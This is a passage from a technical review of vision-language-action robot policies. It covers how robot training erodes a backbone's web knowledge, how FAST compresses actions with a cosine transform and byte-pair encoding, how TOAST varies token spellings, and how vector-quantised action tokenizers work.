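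A robot can also show what it recognises without producing any words. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, built a test around this. An arm has to put a cube on one of three cards with printed emojis, following an instruction that describes the right one. Emojis are everywhere on the web, but fewer than 5% of the concepts they depict appear in the task descriptions of Open X-Embodiment, the robot data used here. Before robot training, the backbone could identify about 90% of the emojis. The researchers recorded how often the arm put the cube on any card and how often it chose the right one, and assumed that

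$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution rate} \times \text{recognition rate}$$

If the arm reaches some card in 90 of 100 trials and the right card in 36 of those 90, the execution rate is 90% and the recognition rate is 40%.

The baseline was a policy in the style of π0, which outputs continuous actions. It was trained on 913,000 robot trajectories and then fine-tuned on the task with a separate set of emojis. In a simpler version of the task on a real arm, the robot only had to touch the right card. It touched a card in all 30 trials, but the right one in just 11, compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

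Robot training can therefore destroy more than the habit of answering in text, since the policy could no longer use its knowledge of emojis to choose where to move. That knowledge might still exist in the network without affecting the robot's actions. A further result from Zhang and colleagues makes this plausible. Practice at naming emojis in plain images during robot training didn't improve the model's recognition of emojis on the table, but practice on images of printed emojis in the same tabletop scene improved it a great deal.

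Measuring how quickly a model relearns a task is another way to look for hidden knowledge. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) does this with π0, trained on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence. After π0 learned a further task, the researchers retrained its backbone on the previous one. It regained its earlier peak performance in 6 to 11% of the original number of training steps. A small transformer without pretraining needed 1.4 to 1.9 times its original number of steps on three of the four suites, and a third of that number on the fourth. π0 had evidently kept most of what it needed for the earlier task, even though it could no longer do it well.

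The test covered only the immediately preceding task, and all the tasks used the same robot and action format. Someone could run the same experiment on question answering by fine-tuning OpenVLA on a few visual questions and counting the training steps until it answers as well as Prismatic. If a few dozen steps were enough, its zero scores would mostly reflect the loss of a way of answering.

The forgetting in the study's title is the loss of earlier robot tasks, which is different from OpenVLA's forgetting. Resistance to it depends on replay, which means mixing stored examples of those tasks into the new training. With 20% of the old data, π0 lost nothing on average on earlier tasks, and GR00T N1.5, another pretrained VLA, lost about 3 percentage points. Small policies without pretraining lost 13 to 25 points. Without replay, the two pretrained models lost 56 to 76 points on the two suites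 tested.

### A gap in vision

Unfamiliar tokens are a problem at the output, but the backbone's input may fit robot control badly too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, compared nine VLMs as robot backbones without using action tokens. They added one learned query to the input, and a small network turned the result into continuous actions. The new parts made up less than 1% of the parameters. They then froze different parts of three backbones during robot training, with these success rates on the BridgeV2 tasks in SimplerEnv:

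| Backbone | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 49.0% |
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% | 52.3% |

Freezing the vision encoder cut success by 21 to 42 points. The number of trainable parameters can't explain this, because the 7-billion-parameter model with a frozen encoder had twice as many trainable parameters as the fully trained smaller model. Freezing the word embeddings made little difference, but these policies don't output tokens, so that result is not evidence about whether new action tokens need training.

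One possible explanation is that VLMs have seen few simulated images. To test this, the researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict FAST tokens from real BridgeV2 images, then used it as the backbone of a continuous policy. This extra step raised success from 27.6% to only 28.0% when the vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, but to 45.7% when the encoder was trained during the first step and frozen afterwards. Since real images were enough to produce the gain, the encoder was apparently missing visual detail that matters for control but isn't needed for answering questions.

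In the same experiment, training a VLM to predict action tokens did not make it a worse starting point for control. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026) reports a similar result for the same model trained on action tokens using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Later success changed by about −2 to +3 points, depending on the benchmark and the action head.

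If question answering and control need different visual detail, a low score on visual questions may matter less for a robot. In *VLM4VLA*, VLMs that answered questions better made better policies on Calvin, a simulated benchmark in which a robot does up to five tasks in a row, but there was no clear relation on SimplerEnv and LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, with 60.4%. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, got 44.8% on SimplerEnv. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 trials, so a good part of that spread is probably chance. The disagreement between benchmarks is still a reason not to use question answering as a measure of how well a model will control a robot.

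Training VLMs on robot-related questions did not reliably help either. The researchers tried seven such variants, including pointing at objects and judging distances, and all did slightly worse on Calvin than the original models. Lin and colleagues found gains of up to 4 points on LIBERO's Long suite and losses of up to 8 on SimplerEnv. The content of the language may matter more than the amount. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model that wrote nothing before acting scored 19.0%. Writing down the goal first lowered the score by 1.2 points, while writing down the hand's next movement raised it by 4.1.

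VLM pretraining still matters. When Lin and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 19.4% on SimplerEnv and from 92.4% to 66.6% on LIBERO's Long suite. A robot backbone has to keep much of what it learned from the web while its vision changes substantially.

Yu and colleagues tried to get both by using two copies of the backbone. One copy stays frozen, while the other trains on robot data and receives the frozen copy's internal representations at each layer. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 64.5%. Training both copies gave 58.8%, so the benefit of freezing one seems to go beyond the extra size. On a real arm trained to pick up red, green and blue blocks, the two-copy model picked up a yellow block in only 15 of 30 trials, though this was better than the single copy's 9.

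### Separating the three causes

Ordinary robot training makes the model output unfamiliar symbols, shows it only narrow data, and changes all its parameters. Any of the three could cause forgetting, and OpenVLA's training combines them all. The table compares models that differ in some of these respects. Its question scores, from before and after robot training, are averages over the eleven of Hancock and colleagues' tests that are scored from 0 to 100. The emoji results come from the real arm.

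| Model | Action output | Data | Parameters trained | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Rarely used tokens | Robot only | All | Questions: 37.2 → 6.3 |
| ECoT | Written reasoning, then rarely used tokens | Robot only | All | Questions: 37.2 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Written plans, then numbers with placeholder digits | Robot only | LoRA | Questions: 63.9 → 58.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Written plans, then ordinary numbers | Robot only | LoRA | Questions: 63.9 → 59.6 |
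| Emoji baseline | Continuous | Robot only | All | 11 of 30 emojis |
| Emoji, binned | 256 overwritten tokens | Robot only | All | 10 of 30 emojis |
| Emoji, co-trained | Continuous | Robot and emoji questions | All | 26 of 30 emojis |

Hancock and colleagues trained the two Gemma models identically except for the digits, so comparing them isolates the effect of unfamiliar symbols. The models' scores differ by 1.6 points, almost entirely because of one chart-reading test, and both average about 59.7 on the other ten tests. With LoRA, the choice of symbols therefore had almost no effect on how much the model forgot. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA seems mainly responsible for preventing forgetting.

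The emoji experiment tests the same thing with all parameters being trained. In the real-arm trials, the continuous baseline and the binned model both did no better than chance. The baseline has no action tokens, so a model can lose this knowledge without any unfamiliar symbols. Because both models scored at chance, these trials can't show whether action tokens do further damage. In simulation, where scores had more room to differ, Zhang and colleagues found somewhat worse recognition with bins.

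Training all the parameters matters much more. ECoT and the Gemma model with placeholder digits both trained only on BridgeV2, write text before acting, and use unfamiliar action tokens, but ECoT lost nearly everything while Gemma lost about 6 points. The backbones differ in size and quality, so the comparison isn't clean. The emoji task provides a better one. When Zhang and colleagues used LoRA for both robot pretraining and fine-tuning, with the same robot data and continuous outputs, recognition in simulation rose above 90%.

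Part of LoRA's advantage is that the model learns less. The LoRA policy needed about 20,000 fine-tuning steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, while the fully trained baseline needed 2,000 to 5,000. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they skipped robot pretraining and fine-tuned the VLM directly on the task, an approach they call freezing. On the real arm, this policy chose correctly in 20 of the 28 trials where it touched a card, but it had trained on the task four times as long as the others. Zhang and colleagues doubt that either approach would scale to difficult movements.

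Full-parameter training can do harm even when the model is trained to output only text. Lin and colleagues trained VLMs on visual questions before turning them into robot policies, and LoRA gave a better starting point for control than training all the weights. Full training did more harm to VLMs that were weaker to begin with.

But changing every weight can't be enough to cause forgetting, since VLMs acquire their abilities that way. The data must also be narrow. The continual-learning experiments show this most clearly. Both pretrained models output continuous actions, and the robot and action format stayed the same across tasks. The models still lost most of their earlier skills when trained without the old data, but kept nearly all of them when a fifth of it was included.

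Co-training applies the same remedy to web knowledge, with mixed results. It raised emoji recognition from 11 to 26 of 30, but the training questions were made for exactly that skill and set in a similar scene. MolmoAct kept its ability to read but not its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Yu and colleagues saw a collapse even with equal amounts of robot and question data, which is hard to explain if half of the training examples required answers in words. The learning rate, the choice of questions or a mismatch with the test format might be responsible, but their results don't show which.

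Forgetting most likely comes from training all the weights on narrow data, and unfamiliar symbols probably add little. The evidence lacks a model that writes its actions as ordinary text while all its parameters train on robot data alone. If this explanation is right, that model should forget nearly as much as OpenVLA. Familiar symbols may matter more for using knowledge than for keeping it. Gemma's two versions did about equally well on visual questions, but the one with ordinary numbers did better on the robot, especially when a task required knowledge from the web.

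## Compressing motion with a cosine transform before prediction

Unfamiliar symbols seem to do little harm, so the redundancy of motor commands is the more pressing problem. FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization), which Pertsch and colleagues published in January 2025, addresses only the redundancy. Its tokens still overwrite the least-used entries in the backbone's vocabulary, but each one describes part of the shape of a full second of motion. FAST combines two old compression techniques. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG uses for images, turns a smooth motion into a few large numbers and many that are nearly zero. Byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabularies of many language models, then compresses those numbers into a short sequence of tokens.

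### From a motion to a list of integers

FAST first puts every dimension of the action on a common scale. If $q_{1}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of a dimension in the training data, a command $a$ becomes

$$x = 2\,\frac{a-q_{1}}{q_{99}-q_{1}} - 1$$

so almost all values lie between −1 and 1. As in OpenVLA's binning, the percentiles stop a few stray values from stretching the scale. The common scale also makes it easier to combine data from robots with different ranges of motion.

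The DCT then rewrites each dimension of the chunk, separately, as a sum of cosine waves. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, specify the orthonormal type-II version. For a dimension with values $x_0,\dots,x_{H-1}$, it gives $H$ coefficients:

$$C_k = s_k \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} x_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{H}\left(t+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right), \qquad s_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{H}},\quad s_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{H}}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1$$

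Each coefficient measures how much of one wave the motion contains. The wave for $k=0$ is flat, so $C_0$ captures the average value. The wave for $k=1$ goes through half a cycle over the chunk and captures a steady drift from one end to the other. Higher values of $k$ stand for quicker wiggles. Adding the waves back together recovers the motion exactly:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} s_k\, C_k \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{H}\left(t+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

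FAST then multiplies each coefficient by a scale $\gamma$ and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which loses information. Pertsch and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$, so any coefficient smaller than 0.05 in absolute value becomes zero.

Take a chunk of four steps in which one joint moves steadily: [0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3]. Its coefficients are about [0.30, −0.22, 0, −0.02]. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives [3, −2, 0, 0], so two integers now describe the whole movement. To decode, FAST divides by 10 and applies the inverse transform to [0.3, −0.2, 0, 0]:

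| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Decoded | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| Error | 0.019 | −0.004 | 0.004 | −0.019 |

The largest error is about 0.02, or 1% of the range from −1 to 1. The decoded joint still moves steadily in the right direction, but it starts slightly late and stops slightly early.

Errors of about 0.02 seem typical for the released tokenizer. Lee and colleagues measured a mean squared error of about 0.0003 on LIBERO and 0.0005 on DROID, and the square root of each is about 0.02. They used chunks of 400 milliseconds, though Pertsch and colleagues had built the tokenizer for chunks of one second. Rounding to 256 bins over the same range gives an error of at most 0.004. Pertsch and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors of the two methods as comparable at their default settings, perhaps because binning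 also clips outliers, which adds to its error.

Because the transform is orthonormal, the squared errors in the coefficients add up to the squared errors in the motion. Rounding changes a coefficient by at most 0.05, so the root-mean-square error in a chunk can't exceed 0.05. The guarantee is weaker when the commands are changes in position, because an error in $C_0$ shifts every step in the same direction. If each of 20 steps can move the hand up to 40 mm either way, that error alone can leave the hand up to 9 mm from its target after one second. The policy then has to correct the error using the next camera image.

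The transform also solves a problem with applying byte-pair encoding to binned tokens, which is that the same movement produces completely different symbols when it starts from another position. Adding a constant to every value in a chunk changes only $C_0$, so a reach that starts ten degrees further round shares all but one of its integers with the original.

### From integers to tokens

A one-second chunk at 20 Hz for an arm with seven action dimensions still has 140 integers, most of them zero. FAST writes them out as a single sequence with the low frequencies first: $C_0$ for every dimension, then $C_1$ for every dimension, and so on. The model therefore predicts the overall shape of the motion before the details. Pertsch and colleagues found that this order gave steadier behaviour on the robot than writing out all the frequencies for one dimension before starting the next.

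Byte-pair encoding shortens the line. In text, it starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of writing, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In English, it might merge "t" and "h" early on, and later merge "th" with "e". To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Each symbol stands for a fixed string of characters, so decoding recovers the text exactly.

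FAST does the same with integers instead of letters. Two adjacent zeros are by far the most common pair, so they merge first. These pairs then merge into runs of four and eight zeros, and a long run soon fits into one token. Other merges combine values that often occur together, such as those for two joints that tend to move at the same time.

Suppose a second joint in the earlier example stays at 0.1 throughout. Its coefficients are [0.2, 0, 0, 0], which become [2, 0, 0, 0]. Listing both joints' coefficients from lowest to highest frequency gives the sequence 3, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the vocabulary has a token for four zeros, the sequence takes five tokens. If it also has one for "3, 2", the sequence takes four, compared with eight for binning.

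The vocabulary size is the second of FAST's two settings. Pertsch and colleagues used 1,024 entries and a scale of 10 for every tokenizer they built on a single dataset, and found that neither choice mattered much. The vocabulary is the only part that has to be learned from data, which they say takes seconds to minutes. *ActionCodec* (2026) reports that encoding takes 0.11 milliseconds per chunk.

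To move the robot, the software reverses each step. It expands the tokens into integers, puts them back in a table of dimensions and frequencies, divides by the scale, inverts the transform and undoes the normalisation. This only works if the tokens expand to the right number of integers, and the model may generate tokens that don't.

### Why the token count hardly depends on the control frequency

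Pertsch and colleagues counted the tokens for one second of motion in four datasets:

| Dataset | Numbers per action | Control frequency | Binning | FAST | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 | 1.75 times |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 | 3.6 times |
| Table bussing | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 | 5.0 times |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 | 13.2 times |

From DROID to shirt folding, the number of binned tokens per arm more than triples, while the number of FAST tokens per arm stays between 26 and 29. BridgeV2 produces fewer FAST tokens because, at 5 Hz, it has only 35 integers to compress.

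A higher sampling rate adds coefficients, but they represent higher frequencies, which are almost absent from smooth arm motion. Suppose the joint in the example moves from 0 to 0.3 in 40 steps instead of four. The transform now gives 40 coefficients, which round to 9, −6, 0, −1 and then 36 zeros. Sampling ten times as often has added only one non-zero integer, and byte-pair encoding can pack the zeros into a few tokens, whereas binning would need 40 tokens instead of four.

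The count isn't perfectly constant, because the coefficients of a given curve grow with the square root of the number of samples. That is why the first two integers went from 3 and −2 to 9 and −6, and why a third no longer rounded to zero.

Abrupt changes compress less well. If a gripper snaps from open to shut halfway through a 20-step chunk, its signal contains many frequencies, and ten of its 20 integers are non-zero. Most chunks contain no such change, so the average number of non-zero integers stays low, but the chunks in which the robot grasps or releases something often decide whether a task succeeds.

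Compression also carries over to other data. *ActionCodec* reports an average of 24.3 tokens for a 20-step chunk on LIBERO. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) applied the released tokenizer to a new robot dataset without adjusting it and got 42.1 tokens per chunk.

### What compression did for the policies

After compression, the model learns from a few dozen tokens that are hard to guess from their neighbours. When Pertsch and colleagues used the transform in the artificial spline task, the error stayed low at every sampling rate. On robots, FAST policies learned table bussing and shirt folding, while binned policies with the same backbone had made no progress on either task.

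Policies trained without byte-pair encoding performed between binning and full FAST, because they used the transform but kept the full sequence length. They had to predict every rounded coefficient as its own token, which meant 700 tokens for one second of shirt folding. Pertsch and colleagues explain that the many zero coefficients dilute the learning signal and that generating hundreds of tokens slows the robot.

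If redundancy is the main problem, compression should help most at high control frequencies and little at low ones. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) trained policies on LIBERO, whose control frequency they give as 10 Hz, half the figure that Lian and colleagues use. Their one-second chunks therefore have only 10 steps, or 70 tokens when binned. With all the training data, binning succeeded 89.5% of the time and FAST, with a vocabulary of 512 entries, 92.4%. With a sixteenth of the data, binning was slightly ahead, at 37.8% against 34.4%. These small differences are what we would expect if redundancy is the main problem, and they make the poor FAST results of Liu and colleagues less surprising. They also mean that a comparison on LIBERO is weak evidence about folding shirts at 50 Hz.

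Pertsch and colleagues also trained a FAST policy on DROID, the dataset that OpenVLA's developers had dropped. Training on the 75,000 episodes marked as successful took about four days on eight H100 processors. They then ran the policy in rooms that were not in its training data, with new objects and camera angles, and gave it instructions in ordinary language. They describe it as the first DROID policy tested this way without further training. Their scored evaluation had 44 trials over 16 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup.

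Physical Intelligence also sent the policy to three American universities, where it managed simple tasks in every setting. Nobody measured success rates there, so the trials are better evidence that the policy works in varied settings than that it works reliably. Compression probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement over OpenVLA. The new policy also predicted actions in chunks, used a wrist camera, and trained on data that excluded moments when the robot stood still.

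### Matching flow matching for a fifth of the computing time

For fast robots, the original π0 is a stronger baseline than binning, because it produces continuous actions by flow matching and could already fold laundry. Pertsch and colleagues trained π0-FAST, a version of the model, on the same mixture of robot data, which included 903 million time steps from Physical Intelligence's own robots. π0-FAST matched the original across the test tasks, including laundry folding, with a fifth of the GPU hours. When both models were trained with the same amount of compute, π0-FAST was clearly better.

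The advantage depended on the amount of data. When trained on single tasks, the two versions did about equally well on LIBERO and shirt folding, each with less than 50 hours of data. On the larger table-bussing dataset, π0-FAST reached high performance in a third of the training steps that the flow-matching version needed. On DROID, it also followed instructions better than the flow-matching version, which often ignored them. Pertsch and colleagues left the reason for this difference to later work.

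Lee and colleagues also found that π0-FAST did better than π0 on DROID, across eight tasks with ten trials each, when both stopped to compute each chunk. On LIBERO, however, they list 88.8% for π0-FAST and 94.2% for π0. Their own version of π0-FAST, with shorter chunks and a different way of choosing tokens, reached 96.0%, so the cosine representation alone can't explain the original version's lower score.

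The saving applies only to training. On the robot, π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, while the flow-matching version takes about 100. This is one reason some later systems are trained to predict FAST tokens but use continuous outputs to control the robot.

### One vocabulary for many robots

A vocabulary built on one dataset contains the combinations of integers that are common there, so a new robot would normally need its own. To avoid this, Pertsch and colleagues built FAST+ on about a million one-second chunks from single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots, at control frequencies from 5 to 50 Hz. For many of the robots, they included the same motion as joint angles, as hand positions in the room and as hand positions relative to the camera. They padded every action with zeros to 32 numbers so that all the robots fitted one format.

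FAST+ at least halved the number of tokens on datasets kept out of the million chunks it was trained on. These datasets covered humanoids, hands with many fingers, and a self-driving car with two numbers per action. Pertsch and colleagues tested only compression on these machines and trained no policies for them. Where they did train policies, FAST+ closely matched the vocabularies built for each dataset, but its training data included data from their real-robot test tasks.

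Independent results are less favourable for FAST+. On LIBERO, Shirai and colleagues compared it with a FAST vocabulary they built from a million DROID chunks. With all the training data, FAST+ succeeded 85.7% of the time and the rebuilt version 92.4%. With half the data, the rates fell to 59.4% and 83.8%. FAST+ also did worse than plain binning at every amount of data.

The cause is uncertain because the two vocabularies differ in several ways. FAST+ has 2,048 entries and the rebuilt version has 512, so each FAST+ token appears less often in a small training set. Pertsch and colleagues also padded actions with zeros to reach 32 numbers, which may have produced merges that are of little use for a seven-number arm. Refitting takes minutes, so building a vocabulary for the task looks like the safer choice when demonstrations are few.

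*MolmoAct2* (2026) gives another reason to rebuild FAST+, which is that its training data are not fully public. The MolmoAct2 team trained an open version on a million sequences, 90% of them split equally among the three types of robot the team cared about most. The open version uses the same principle and the same number of entries, 2,048.

Another variant keeps the compression but changes the symbols. *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the number of each FAST token in ordinary digits, so the backbone needs no new vocabulary. Using this format to choose among 16 actions proposed by a separate continuous network gave 96.8% on LIBERO, compared with 94.4% for standard FAST tokens and 94.9% for uncompressed actions written as text. The gain suggests that the statistical and representational shifts are worth addressing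 together, at least for judging actions. But tokens 512 and 513 may stand for quite different motions, so the model can't use what it knows about nearby numbers.

### Many spellings of the same motion

A small change in a motion can change where byte-pair encoding merges symbols, a side effect that matters more for robots than for text. For example, if one zero in a run of eight becomes a 1, several shorter tokens have to replace the single token for eight zeros. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) illustrates this by adding noise to one chunk. A little noise left the division into tokens intact, but more noise changed it and caused many insertions and deletions. Two nearly identical demonstrations can therefore give the model quite different token strings to learn.

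The same motion can be written as many different token sequences. If the vocabulary has tokens for one, two and four zeros, for example, a run of five zeros can be written in ten ways. All ten decode to the same movement, but byte-pair encoding always produces the same one, and the cross-entropy loss treats the other nine as errors. A policy trained on few demonstrations may memorise the particular token sequence along with the motion.

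Shirai and colleagues' tokenizer, TOAST, varies the spelling during training. It keeps the normalisation, the transform and the scale of 10, but replaces byte-pair encoding with a unigram model, which gives each vocabulary entry $v$ a probability $p(v)$. To build the vocabulary, the unigram model starts with a large set of candidate entries and removes the least useful ones until 512 remain. The probability of a spelling $\mathbf{t}=(t_1,\dots,t_N)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

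$$P(\mathbf{t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(t_i)$$

Each time a demonstration comes up in training, TOAST finds the 64 most probable spellings and draws one with probability proportional to $P(\mathbf{t})^{\alpha}$. Suppose a single zero has probability 0.2 and a double zero 0.1. Two zeros in a row then have a probability of 0.1 as one token and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 as two. TOAST would pick the single token 71% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and 52% of the time with $\alpha=0.1$, the value for LIBERO. On the robot, the policy generates tokens and decodes them as before. The idea comes from machine translation, where Kudo (2018) introduced it as subword regularisation.

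The table gives success rates on LIBERO for different fractions of the training data. "TOAST, fixed spelling" uses the same vocabulary but always picks the same spelling. BEAST, a related method, describes motion with B-splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces) instead of cosine waves.

| Training data | Binning | FAST, rebuilt | BEAST | TOAST, fixed spelling | TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
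| All | 89.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| 1/2 | 80.0% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| 1/4 | 70.7% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 1/8 | 56.4% | 55.7% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| 1/16 | 37.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 36.0% | 42.8% |

Varying the spelling makes almost no difference with all the data, but it improves on the fixed spelling by 6.8 points with a sixteenth of the data. With a quarter of the data or less, TOAST is ahead of the best of the other four methods by about 4 to 5 points, and those four are within 3.5 points of each other. When demonstrations are scarce at this control frequency, varying the spelling therefore seems to matter more than the choice of compression.

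Varied spelling also seems to improve what the policy learns about the motion itself. Shirai and colleagues measured the loss on held-out recordings. A policy trained on one spelling had a much higher loss on the alternatives, as expected, and TOAST nearly removed that gap. TOAST also had a lower loss on the standard spelling (1.146 against 1.252 with an eighth of the data), although it was trained less on that spelling. The sampling added almost nothing to the training time.

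The team trained policies for four tasks on a real arm at 20 Hz, using 60 to 200 demonstrations per task. TOAST succeeded in 50.8% of trials, compared with 35.0% for the fixed spelling and 30.8% for FAST+. The policies with fixed tokenization often failed at movements that required precision, such as grasping the rim of a plate or reaching a drawer handle. The 15.8-point gain over the fixed spelling is larger than any on LIBERO. Each method was tested in 90 trials per task, far more than in most real-robot comparisons.

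TOAST also casts doubt on two of FAST's design choices. It writes out all the frequencies of one dimension before starting the next, an order that Pertsch and colleagues rejected. With all the data, the two orders scored 91.4% and 91.3%, but with a sixteenth of the data, TOAST's order scored 6.8 points higher. FAST's other choice was to build its vocabulary on as much varied data as possible. When Shirai and colleagues built it only on the sixteenth of LIBERO used to train the policy, success rose from 42.8% to 49.8%. They suggest that such a vocabulary has more tokens that match the task's movements, which gives the sampling more plausible spellings to choose from.

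All these policies started from a VLM with no robot training, so that earlier training would not favor any tokenizer. A policy already trained on thousands of hours of robot data may depend less on how a few hundred demonstrations are tokenized, so the gain could be smaller. The experiments also covered only one type of robot arm, and none ran at 50 Hz, where FAST's advantage over binning is greatest.

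## Learning the action vocabulary with a neural network

FAST and TOAST use the same cosine waves for every robot. A learned tokenizer uses a neural network to find the basic shapes of motion in the data, so it can use its tokens for movements that robots make. Its designers also choose the number of tokens per chunk in advance. But the tokens have no meaning in text, and a network trained only to compress motion may group movements in ways that are hard to predict from a camera image.

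### Vector quantisation

Most learned tokenizers are versions of the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017. An encoder network turns an action chunk $a$ into a short vector $x$, the latent vector. The quantiser compares $x$ with a codebook of $K$ learned vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ and picks the nearest one. A decoder network then turns that entry back into a chunk $\hat a$:

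$$x = E(a), \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|x-e_j\|^2, \qquad \hat a = D(e_k)$$

The index $k$ is the token.

Picking the nearest entry gets in the way of training. A tiny change in $x$ normally leaves $k$ the same, so no gradient passes through this step. The usual solution is to copy the gradient at $e_k$ straight back to $x$, as if the two were the same vector. The encoder can then learn from the reconstruction error, but the codebook can't, so the loss needs two more terms. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VQ-VLA*, write it as

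$$L = \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|\mathrm{sg}(x)-e_k\|^2 + \|x-\mathrm{sg}(e_k)\|^2\right)$$

with $\lambda = 4$. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The two terms in brackets are therefore always equal in size but have different effects. The first moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output. The second, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the entry, so that the encoder doesn't drift away faster than the codebook can follow.

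Engineers then freeze the tokenizer, convert all the demonstrations into indices, and train the policy with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to predict them. On the robot, the decoder turns the predicted indices back into actions.

### Residual and finite scalar quantisation

If a tokenizer used one codebook of 256 entries and one token per chunk, the robot would have only 256 different motions. Residual quantisation gets more out of the same number of entries by using several codebooks in turn, each of which encodes the error left by the ones before:

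$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - e^{(i)}_{k_i}, \qquad \hat x = \sum_i e^{(i)}_{k_i}$$

Suppose the encoder outputs $x = (0.8, 0.3)$, and there are two codebooks with four entries each:

| Entry | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) |

The nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), which leaves an error of (−0.2, 0.3), of length 0.36. The entry in the second codebook nearest to that error is (−0.2, 0.2). The tokens are therefore 1 and 2, and the decoder receives (0.8, 0.2). The remaining error has length 0.1.

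Eight stored vectors give 16 combinations here, and seven codebooks of 256 entries give about $7\times10^{16}$. The first token matters most, because a wrong first token can shift the result by 2, while a wrong second token shifts it by at most 0.57.

Part of a learned codebook can go unused, because an entry that is never the nearest one receives no training. According to *X-Tokenizer*, action codebooks commonly collapse until less than a tenth of their entries are in use. Finite scalar quantisation avoids this by having no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, a squashing function keeps each within a fixed range, and the quantiser rounds each to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels for four numbers, there are $8\times5\times5\times5 = 1{,}000$ possible codes. If the four numbers land on levels 5, 2, 0 and 4, counting from zero, the token is $5 + 8\times2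 + 40\times0 + 200\times4 = 821$. Because the levels are fixed, training does not need the two extra loss terms.

### From single tasks to synthetic data

Behavior Transformer (2022) grouped single actions into clusters, then predicted a cluster and a continuous correction to it. VQ-BeT (2024) replaced the clusters with a two-codebook residual quantiser. QueST (2024) compressed whole chunks of actions, and the version that Liu and colleagues tested turned 32 time steps into eight tokens. MiniVLA (2024), a smaller relative of OpenVLA built on a language model with half a billion parameters, brought vector quantisation to VLAs.

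According to Wang and colleagues, systems of this kind needed a new tokenizer for every task. They trained their own, VQ-VLA, on more than 100 times as much data, much of it from simulators. They reasoned that a simulated arm moves much like a real one even where the simulated images look wrong, and the tokenizer takes only the movements as input. It uses convolutions over time and residual quantisation to compress five actions at once, and it replaces the bins in OpenVLA.

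The results are stronger evidence for the tokenizer than for steady improvement with more training data. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 short simulated tasks, OpenVLA with its original bins succeeded 73.5% of the time. With a tokenizer trained on 30,000 sequences from the ManiSkill simulator, success fell to 14.4%. Adding 10,000 sequences from another simulator, RLBench, raised it to 81.0%. A jump that large from a third more data doesn't look like steady scaling. The ManiSkill recordings may have lacked some movement that LIBERO requires, or one training run may have gone wrong.

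Wang and colleagues started with a tokenizer trained on the Open X-Embodiment recordings and added simulated data from LIBERO and ManiSkill. On a real arm, this gave two or three more successes in 20 trials on each of the three tasks for which they list results for every version. A tokenizer trained on LIBERO alone did about as well as the one trained on real recordings, which is better evidence that simulated motion is a good substitute for real motion.

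They also provide some of the most direct evidence that binned policies copy their own output. To separate the benefit of the new tokens from that of chunking, they trained OpenVLA to output five binned actions in a row. Success on LIBERO-90 fell from 74.8% with single actions to 66.5% with chunks, while the learned tokens reached 86.6%. On the real arm, at 20 Hz, the policy with binned chunks put a toy in a basket in none of 20 trials, the one with single binned actions in four, and the one with learned tokens in nine. The actions within a binned chunk were nearly identical and the arm moved slowly, so copying can evidently hurt performance even in chunks that last a quarter of a second.

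### Separate codebooks, and the robot's current position

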